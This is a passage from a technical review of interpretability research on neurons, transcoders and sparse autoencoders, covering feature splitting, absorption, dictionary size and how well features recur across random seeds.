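Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that the disagreement arises because researchers have usually judged a neuron by the texts that activate it, not by what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. It looks polysemantic, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled,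 neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

If neurons are better units than researchers thought, a transcoder might learn many of the same units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each gated neuron as two units because the direction it responds to depends on the sign of its activation. A gated neuron activates strongly when its gate projection is positive and its up projection is far from zero in either direction. It then responds mainly to $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ if its activation is positive and to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ if it is negative. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder matches one of these directions and its decoder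 matches the same neuron's output vector. The cutoff for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. In most of the transcoders, neuron features form a distinct cluster, so the definition does not depend entirely on the cutoff.

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features. With a cutoff of 0.6, they made up 8.9% of the features in a Gemma 3 4B transcoder two-thirds of the way through the model and 63.8% of its feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. The shares were lower with a stricter cutoff of 0.7 when averaged over the second half of each model. Neuron features then accounted for more than half of the activations in seven of the 13 transcoders and for 14% to 48% in the other six.

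Neuron features are also common in circuits. In attribution graphs from nine transcoders, they made up 38% to 77% of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers, but at most 33% in the first third. A late-layer feature in such a graph may therefore just duplicate a neuron, while more of the early-layer features do not match one.

#### Which features recur

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with only the random seed differing within each pair. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. The transcoders used the TopK rule, here keeping only the 64 most active features on each token.

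| Features in the transcoder | Recurring features | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Recurring features that match a neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 32 times as large little more than doubled the number of recurring features. The largest dictionary had 22,000, close to the layer's 20,480 units when each neuron's positive and negative signs are counted separately. Most recurring features were neuron features in every dictionary except the largest, where just under half were. SAEs trained on the block's output showed the same pattern, with 83.4% of neuron features recurring, compared with 1.2% of the others.

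Part of the reason may be that TopK training barely changes many of the other features. Their encoders had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, while the median for neuron features was close to zero. Each seed has different starting directions, so features that stay near them will not match across seeds.

A different training method weakens the link between recurrence and neurons. In JumpReLU transcoders, a feature is active only when its input exceeds a learned threshold. With about 262,000 features, these transcoders had 67,000 recurring features, of which at most 13,000 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the other recurring features, which do not match single neurons but are too consistent to be left over from random initialization.

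A dictionary's starting directions can also strongly affect how closely it follows the neurons. When the researchers started each encoder near a neuron's input direction, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 rose from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss, and did so faster. The standard training objective therefore barely distinguishes between dictionaries that follow the neurons closely and those that don't.

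#### The Jacobian test

A recurring feature could still be a poor description of how the block works, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians. A block's Jacobian is a matrix that records how fast each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. For a transcoder, it is a sum over the active features:

$$J = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}$$

where $e_f$ is a feature's encoder vector and $d_f$ its decoder vector. If the transcoder responds to small changes as the block does, the two Jacobians have a cosine similarity near 1.

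In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about 0.3 for its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for its remaining features. An equal number of the block's most active neurons did better than the transcoder, by 0.1 to 0.2 in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models tested. This fits Olah's warning that a transcoder can predict a block's output without computing it the way the block does.

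The test favors neuron features because the block's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron. Other features could still have matched it if their terms had summed to the same total, but they did not. A more important limitation is that a Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes, whereas ablating a feature is a large change.

An ablation experiment on arithmetic gave a less clear result. Addition in Llama 3.1 8B depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, and zeroing them lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, while removing only the 63 whose decoders closely matched the neurons lowered it to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing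 the 24 along with the 63 lowered accuracy by about 45 points more than removing the 63 alone, which suggests that the 24 do contribute when the others are missing.

### What transcoders add

Transcoders reconstruct a block's output much better than its most active neurons do. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only those neurons changed the model's predictions a lot and gave a reconstruction error larger than the variance of the output, so always guessing the average output would have been more accurate. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to correct the pruned output at each layer. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions then fell below that of transcoders, but the reconstruction error stayed higher.

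The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's behaviour. But their comparison is biased towards neurons, because they trained the linear map partly to lower the KL divergence and tested the transcoders without the same correction. A fairer test would add it to both. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's Gemma transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

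Transcoder features are also easier to interpret than neurons at moderate activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked it which unit a new excerpt belonged to. The model did about equally well for neurons and transcoder features when the excerpts were those with the strongest activations, but noticeably worse for neurons when they came from the whole range of activations. This matters for circuits because a neuron may be important on a prompt without being near its maximum activation.

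When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One also responds to "transparent", another responds to colours in general, and the third responds to similar-sounding pieces of words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had features for which the examples that activated them most strongly all contained "red", and two of these features had decoder vectors that were roughly weighted sums of a few neurons' output vectors. But on the same prompt, a Google DeepMind transcoder gave only features that matched single neurons, including the neuron that responds to both "red" and "transparent".

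Transcoders have the clearest advantage over neurons in detecting word pairs such as "social security" and "public health". For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder feature and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it. The text that activated the unit most strongly contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for one kind of transcoder, 2.6% for another and 0.6% for neurons, so the advantage depends heavily on how researchers train the transcoder. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has many more neurons per layer, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

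The difference almost disappears in another test on the same word pairs, in which a simple classifier combines eight neurons to distinguish texts with the pair from texts without it. Its average AUC is at least 0.98 in each of those six layers (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), and transcoder features score only slightly higher. The neurons therefore contain the information about word pairs, although no single neuron is devoted to it. On 113 other classification tasks, such as sentiment and programming language, single neurons did at least as well as single transcoder features in all eight models tested.

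Whether learned features improve on neurons therefore depends on the scoring method and the test. SAE features gave smaller agreement circuits than neurons under integrated gradients but not under RelP, and transcoder features do better than neurons on word pairs only if each pair must have its own unit. A fair comparison must use a scoring method that suits neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski also recommend keeping about 64 neurons per layer and counting each sign separately.

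## Dictionary size

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary contains, whereas a model's architecture fixes its number of heads and neurons. Dictionaries trained on a single layer have ranged from fewer than a thousand features to 34 million. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but they also divide them into different features, so the nodes available to a circuit depend partly on dictionary size. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise making a transcoder at least four times as wide as the block it imitates, although most of the features they gained from extra width did not recur when they changed the seed.

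### New, split and absorbed features

Some features in a larger dictionary represent concepts that a smaller one lacks. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. The SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest features in the 768-feature SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, twice the increase in the larger SAE.

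In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a broad one. Leask and colleagues cite a case from *Towards monosemanticity*, where a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as plain text) became three in a larger dictionary. One responded to letters, another to digits, and the third to encoded ASCII text. Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and for some purposes two features are more useful than one.

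Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature remains but is no longer active on some of the inputs it would be expected to cover. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) traced an example in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own feature.

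Chanin and colleagues showed that the narrow feature can take over the broad one's causal role as well. In an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, a feature that seemed to detect words starting with "S" did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for "short" activated instead. Its decoder vector pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's did, but the feature was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Ablating it had a far larger effect on the model's answer than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

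### Why sparsity leads to absorption

Suppose the word "short" puts two perpendicular directions of length 1 into the residual stream, $p$ for "starts with S" and $c$ for the word itself. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs both at an activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. If the "short" feature's decoder vector is $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, that feature can reconstruct the same activation alone at a strength of 1.41, and the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$. The general feature must then be off for "short" but on for other words with "S". An encoder vector of $p - c$ achieves this:

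$$(p - c) \cdot (p + c) = 0, \qquad (p - c) \cdot p = 1$$

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours absorption.

Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in artificial data built from four concepts, using an SAE with exactly four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. When one concept occurred only alongside another, as "short" does with "starts with S", the general feature switched off whenever the specific one was active. Absorption can therefore occur without excess features, but a larger dictionary has more room for narrow features that can absorb a general one.

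To measure absorption in real models, the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect each first letter from the model's activations. They looked for tokens that the classifier identified correctly but on which all the SAE's main features for that letter were inactive. They counted a token as absorbed if one other feature, pointing at least slightly in the classifier's direction, had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the classifier identified correctly. It was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, and Shi and colleagues report averages of up to about 0.35.

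The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses cases where several features together absorb the general one or where the general feature is only weakened. It also covers only first-letter spelling, so it can't be used to infer how often absorption affects features for other things, such as deception or arithmetic. In Gemma 2 2B, the measurement stops working at layer 18, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token.

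Small dictionaries have a different problem, called hedging, which Shi and colleagues discuss. When a dictionary has too few features, merging concepts that tend to occur together makes reconstruction more accurate. Reducing dictionary size to prevent splitting can therefore produce features that mix several concepts.

### What this would do to a circuit

In the "short" example, suppose a later feature reads only the "starts with S" direction. Without absorption, the general "starts with S" feature has an edge of strength 1 to this later feature, and the "short" feature has none. With absorption, the general feature is inactive and drops out of the graph. The "short" feature now has an edge of strength $1.41 \times 0.71 = 1$, because its decoder vector includes part of the "starts with S" direction. The later feature receives the same input, but the edge now comes from the "short" feature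 instead of the general one.

A researcher who sees only this graph might conclude that the model has memorised the spelling of "short". Ablating the "starts with S" feature to check would have no effect, which would seem to confirm the mistake. Chanin and colleagues warn that this will make sparse circuits harder to find, because describing a behaviour may take many more features than expected.

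Splitting has the clearest effect on circuits that cover many prompts. A "starts with L" node in a small dictionary could become two nodes in a larger one, with "lemon" activating one and "London" the other. Each appears on only some of the prompts, so a rule that keeps only recurring nodes might discard both. When two narrow features are active together, they divide the original edge between them, and either part may fall below the pruning threshold.

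The new concepts that a larger dictionary adds mostly affect error nodes. If a small dictionary has no feature for "make sure", some of the phrase's influence goes through an error node. A larger dictionary can assign that influence to a feature with a clear meaning.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues asked whether some dictionary size would give what they call canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). They trained eight SAEs on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small, doubling the number of features each time from 768 to 98,304. They also used two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

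In SAE stitching, a researcher copies a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rises, the feature probably duplicates information the smaller SAE already had.

Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by decoder direction. They called a feature new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Otherwise they called it a reconstruction feature, meaning that it represents in a different form something the smaller SAE already represents. For the Gemma SAEs they lowered the cutoff to 0.4. They chose both cutoffs after looking at how similarity related to the change in error, so the exact number of new features depends on a cutoff that differs between models.

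In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 (43%) were absent from a smaller SAE with 768. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The difference was not mainly due to random variation between training runs, because 94% of features had a counterpart in another SAE of the same size.

Adding the reworded features duplicates information, so the researchers instead linked similar features in the two SAEs and swapped each linked group as a whole, replacing the old features with the new ones. They added the new features first and then swapped the reworded ones, moving step by step from 768 features to 12,288. The swaps usually reduced the number of active features per token, so the larger SAEs represented similar information more sparsely.

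The new features are evidence that smaller SAEs are incomplete. The largest SAEs may also be incomplete, since reconstruction error was still falling at the last doubling in size. It fell from 2.72 at 768 features to 1.21 at 49,152 and 1.14 at 98,304.

### Breaking features into smaller ones

Some of the reworded features resembled several features in the smaller SAE at once, which ordinary splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate the likely cause with coloured shapes. A small SAE could represent three colours and three shapes with six features, using two for each object. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with just one. This is sparser, but it adds no information and hides that colour and shape are separate.

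To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder vectors instead of a model's activations. It reconstructed the 49,152 decoder vectors of one GPT-2 SAE from 2,304 meta-features, using about four for each vector, and explained 55.47% of the variance. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital "E".

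These decompositions were partly understandable to another language model. Given descriptions of the meta-features for one SAE feature, GPT-4o-mini picked that feature from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-features also closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-feature's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE's reconstructions only slightly worse.

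Leask and colleagues conclude that small SAEs are incomplete, that features in large SAEs are often not atomic, and that no single size is likely to solve both problems. The evidence for incompleteness is stronger, because adding the missing features directly improves reconstruction. The meta-SAE leaves almost half of the variance unexplained, so the parts it lists for an Einstein feature do not fully describe that feature. Absorption could also explain why those parts appear. If the Einstein feature fires in place of general features for scientists and Germans, its decoder vector will contain their directions even if the model also has a separate concept of Einstein. The study covered two models and did not include the largest SAEs, where such mixtures might split into separate features.

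### Features that persist across sizes

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a large enough dictionary separates mixtures into their components. Their theory assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, which they call atoms. If inputs use the atoms in sufficiently varied combinations, this description is essentially unique. Any dictionary smaller than the set of atoms that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

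Their main result, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the $m$ most common. A good enough dictionary with $m$ features will recover atom $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C \cdot T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant. In other words, the dictionary recovers atoms that are common compared with everything it has no room for. As it grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms qualify, while the common ones remain.

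The theorem's guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms the SAE is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. The theorem also requires the SAE to use the right number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. They called a feature persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. For three of the SAE sizes on Gemini, they also trained a second SAE from a different seed. In the table, $k$ is the number of features an SAE may use on each text.

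| Features | $k$ | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched across seeds, Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The test is stricter for smaller SAEs, because a feature from the smallest needs a match in eight larger ones, while a feature from the SAE with 32,768 features needs only two. The last row also has a larger $k$, so the fall in cross-seed matches from 91.8% to 54.5% may not be due to dictionary size alone.

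With 512 features, few features depended on the seed but many disappeared at some larger size, so size mattered a good deal. With 32,768, 45.5% of the features had no match in a second SAE of the same size, only slightly fewer than the 51.5% that did not persist across sizes. Much of the instability in wide dictionaries may therefore come from the training run rather than the change of size. The number of features matched between SAEs of the same size still rose, from 470 to 17,856. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

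These results conflict less with those of Leask and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Peng and colleagues ask how many of a small dictionary's features survive in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues ask how many of a larger dictionary's features are new. A larger dictionary can keep most of the smaller one's features and still add many more.

The disagreement is about whether general features return as the dictionary grows. In the Gemini SAE with 512 features, one feature was active on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, which began with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the best detector for words starting with "a" detected all the "ah" words but only 24% to 39% of the words in each of the other groups, which had their own features. With 131,072 features, a general "a" feature detected at least 93% of each group, and each two-letter beginning also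 had a separate feature.

This recovery may be due more to sparsity than to size, because $k$ rose from 32 to 128 over the same range. When the researchers also gave the smaller SAEs a $k$ of 128, the dip in the middle disappeared. They suggest that splitting may mostly result from allowing too few active features. But raising $k$ did not always make features more stable. In the Gemini SAEs, it lowered persistence to between 39% and 59% at all three sizes in the table.

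Sparsity also matters in small networks, but the evidence there points in the opposite direction. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained SAEs of increasing size on networks with a known limit on the number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features levelled off if the sparsity penalty was adequate but kept rising if it was very weak, which the paper attributes to splitting. The two results may be compatible, because one concerns whether a general feature survives and the other counts how many features the SAE uses. Even so, comparisons of dictionary sizes can give different results at different levels of sparsity.

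Circuit studies usually work with activations inside a language model, where the atomic theory has not yet passed the same tests. Peng and colleagues call residual streams the natural next step. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) gives some related evidence from transformers trained on molecules. In early layers, most features of a small SAE had a good match in larger ones. One-to-one matches were less common, which is consistent with some features having split.

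### How many features there should be

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose, based on what an explanation needs, that features should be atomic interpretable units. They derive five criteria: no two features represent the same concept, no concept is missing, no feature mixes unrelated concepts, no feature goes unused, and only a few features are active on each input.

The first four criteria imply that a dictionary should ideally have one feature per concept. A dictionary with fewer features than concepts must omit or merge some concepts, and one with more must leave features unused or give several of them the same concept. But the number of concepts depends on how finely the researcher divides them. "Punctuation" can be one concept or a dozen, so the framework doesn't identify a good dictionary size.

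Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and found that an average over all features can hide problems in the most important ones. They ranked features by dominance, the average share of an SAE's total activation that a feature accounts for. A language model described each feature, and another used the description to rank three texts by how strongly they would activate the feature. For the most dominant quarter of features, the ranking was exactly right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and two of the seven types of SAE did not show it clearly. In the median SAE, a feature in the most dominant quarter also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature.

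Some of these near-duplicates are active in different contexts, a pattern that Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE with about 65,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small language model, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "its" and "whose". The two were rarely active together, but their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either vector to the residual stream raised the logit of "aim" by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61 on average).

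Two prompts could therefore give circuits whose nodes differ but have nearly the same effect, and a Jaccard index would count those nodes as a complete mismatch. Zhang and Wang recommend checking dominant features before using an SAE to trace circuits, but they did not measure how much sharding changes a circuit.

### Choosing a size or nesting several

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that best suits the task. In their tests, they used the single best feature in each SAE to classify texts from eight datasets, such as reviews with positive or negative sentiment. The relation between size and accuracy was complicated and varied by dataset, which makes a general rule hard to give. Choosing a size is even harder for circuits, because there is often no correct answer to compare the graphs with.

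Bussmann and colleagues instead put several sizes into one dictionary. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has an ordered list of features. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Apart from an auxiliary term, the training loss adds up the errors at each of these sizes:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

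Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. Suppose "starts with S" is one of the first 2,048 features and "short" comes near the end. If the "starts with S" feature switched off on the word "short", the first 2,048 features could not represent the initial letter, and their reconstruction error would rise. The "starts with S" feature therefore has to stay active, and the "short" feature can specialise in what remains.

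They compared this with BatchTopK, a standard design that fixes the average number of active features. Both SAEs read layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and had about 40 active features per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Nesting also reduced the mixing of concepts. In dictionaries of 36,864 features, a meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK SAE's decoder vectors, compared with 42% for the Matryoshka SAE. On most of the tests, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level as they grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, whereas other designs often got worse. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

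The reduction in absorption is large, but it was measured on the same first-letter task as the original evidence. Researchers also still have to choose the nested sizes. Absorption was worse with three groups than with five. Using ten groups reduced it slightly, but the language model's predictions were less accurate when it used the SAE's reconstructions.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that an SAE will learn the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. Zhang and Wang found that descriptions of dominant features in Matryoshka SAEs were four percentage points less accurate than descriptions of the other features. If Peng and colleagues are right, nesting may be unnecessary in a large enough SAE with suitable sparsity, because general and specific features would both appear anyway.

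With nesting, a circuit graph could include "female name" and "Lily" as separate nodes on the same prompt, so a researcher could see whether later features depend on the category or on the particular name. Bussmann and colleagues did not test this on a circuit.

### Rebuilding a circuit with a larger dictionary

Researchers have measured splitting, absorption and persistence in dictionaries, but few studies appear to have rebuilt the same circuit at several dictionary sizes. Most claims about how splitting, absorption and persistence affect circuits are therefore inferred from the dictionary measurements.

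Li and Subramani compared two SAE sizes in Gemma 2 2B. Their main feature circuits used SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer. They suspected that feature splitting in larger SAEs might reduce reuse, the share of a prompt's circuit that recurs across the task, so they repeated the search with about 65,000 features per layer. Reuse did not change for the Mary-and-John sentences or the multiple-choice questions about colours, but it fell slightly for two-digit addition.

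This is evidence against a large effect of splitting on reuse, at least over a fourfold increase in size. But Li and Subramani tested only the three tasks that already had the highest reuse. In the Mary-and-John task, where the recurring features seem to represent the sentence template, a feature could split into several narrower ones that all still recur on every prompt. Reuse also compares prompts within one dictionary, so it can stay the same even if a larger dictionary changes every node in the circuit. Li and Subramani did not match nodes between the smaller and larger SAEs' circuits or compare what the nodes represented.

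## Dictionaries trained from different random seeds

The random seed, which sets a dictionary's starting weights, also changes the features it learns. Two researchers who use the same model, data, dictionary size and training method but different seeds can therefore end up with different nodes for their circuits. To measure how much the dictionaries differ, they first have to decide which features correspond.

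### How researchers match features

Shuffling an SAE's features doesn't change how it works, so feature 12 in one dictionary has no special relation to feature 12 in another. Researchers pair features whose vectors point in similar directions, usually by comparing the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors.

In best-match pairing, each feature of the first dictionary is paired with the most similar feature of the second, and several features can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each feature once and maximises the total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.2 with B2. Best-match pairing pairs both with B1. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.8 + 0.85 is more than 0.9 + 0.2. On real dictionaries the two methods rarely disagree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov,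 Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the sets of features that each method matched and found a Jaccard index of 0.978.

The similarity cutoff matters much more. Most studies use 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. Unrelated features almost never come that close in a space with hundreds of dimensions. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries and found that no pair reached 0.7.

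One-to-one matching gives every feature a partner, so a match means little without a similarity cutoff. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by varying the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared an SAE for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million activations with one trained on 500 million. Matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave the same partner for 66.6% of features, but only 2.2% also had similarities above 0.7 on both. With 50 million activations instead of 5 million, the figures were 83.5% and 28.9%. In one matched pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

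### How many features two seeds share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this definition, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

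Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. These effects help explain why Leask and colleagues found a counterpart for 94% of features when they compared same-sized SAEs, which were also smaller than the ones here.

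Starting SAEs from the same seed can also make their features more similar. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Features from different layers of that collection may therefore match more closely than they would in SAEs trained from different seeds.

### Stable and unstable features

Comparing two SAEs shows how many features recur, but not whether the same ones recur every time. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. For each feature $i$ in one SAE, they calculated a reappearance rate:

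$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a feature at similarity} \geq 0.7}{95}$$

The mean rate was about 0.75, so a second run should contain a match for roughly three-quarters of the features. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, partly because they also required the encoder vectors to match. The two studies also differ in model, dictionary size and SAE placement.

Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if its rate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. They found that 52.2% of features were stable, 9.8% were unstable, and the other 38% fell in between. They then repeated the experiment in 27 combinations of model, layer and dictionary size. In 26 of them, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% to 21.9%. In the other, a dictionary of 65,536 features for a middle layer of Pythia 160M, it was 46.8%. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the unstable share fell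 from 21.9% to 8.8% as the dictionary grew fourfold. This complicates the pattern of less agreement in wider dictionaries, which Paulo and Belrose reported and Peng and colleagues saw in text embeddings.

Stable features matter more to the model's output than unstable ones. The researchers removed random sets of each from the SAE's reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable features because these activate less often and less strongly. Removing the unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction and only slightly worsened the model's next-token predictions. Removing a quarter as many stable features did substantially more damage to both.

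Stable and unstable features also respond to different kinds of text. Among features with reasonably accurate automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of explanations for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature detected "Tor" at the start of a word, and a typical stable one detected "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. In a test with 100 features, GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

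The removal test measures average effects on ordinary text. A circuit for a spelling task could still depend on unstable features, since many of them detect groups of letters.

Researchers who have only one dictionary can estimate which of its features would recur in dictionaries trained from other seeds. Lim and colleagues predicted this from six statistics of a single SAE for Pythia 70M, with an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 using activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature's decoder vector was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be more stable.

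Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest candidates had a correlation of at most 0.03. This is good evidence that the matches were real, and not just a result of features in crowded regions having more chances to find a partner nearby.

### Subspaces that recur without their features

A feature may fail to recur because the second SAE has missed something, or because it describes the same thing with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the second case is common. In each SAE, the unstable features' decoder vectors lay mostly in a lower-dimensional subspace of the activation space. The subspace from one SAE also captured the unstable features of the others well, even though the individual features did not match.

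To show how this could happen, they generated 32-dimensional artificial activations from 100 known features. The first 80 features pointed in general directions through the whole space. The other 20 lay in one plane, a subspace of rank 2. Each activation was the sum of eight features.

Many combinations of directions can produce the same point in a plane. For example,

$$(2,1) = 2\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) = 1\,(1,1) + 1\,(1,0)$$

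An SAE with features along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and another with features along $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ can both reconstruct the same point perfectly with two active features. Reconstruction error then differs little between the two sets, and the starting weights can determine which one the SAE learns. When features are spread across the whole space, fewer alternative sets work about as well.

The SAEs behaved as this explanation predicts. The 80 general features had near-perfect reappearance rates and closely matched the true directions. The features in the plane had a rate of about 0.25, although the subspace they covered was much more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

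The plane is probably only part of the explanation, even in this example. If each SAE had ten random directions exactly in the plane, a feature in one SAE would be within 45 degrees of some feature in another about 95% of the time. The rate of 0.25 therefore suggests that many of the learned features also pointed partly out of the plane.

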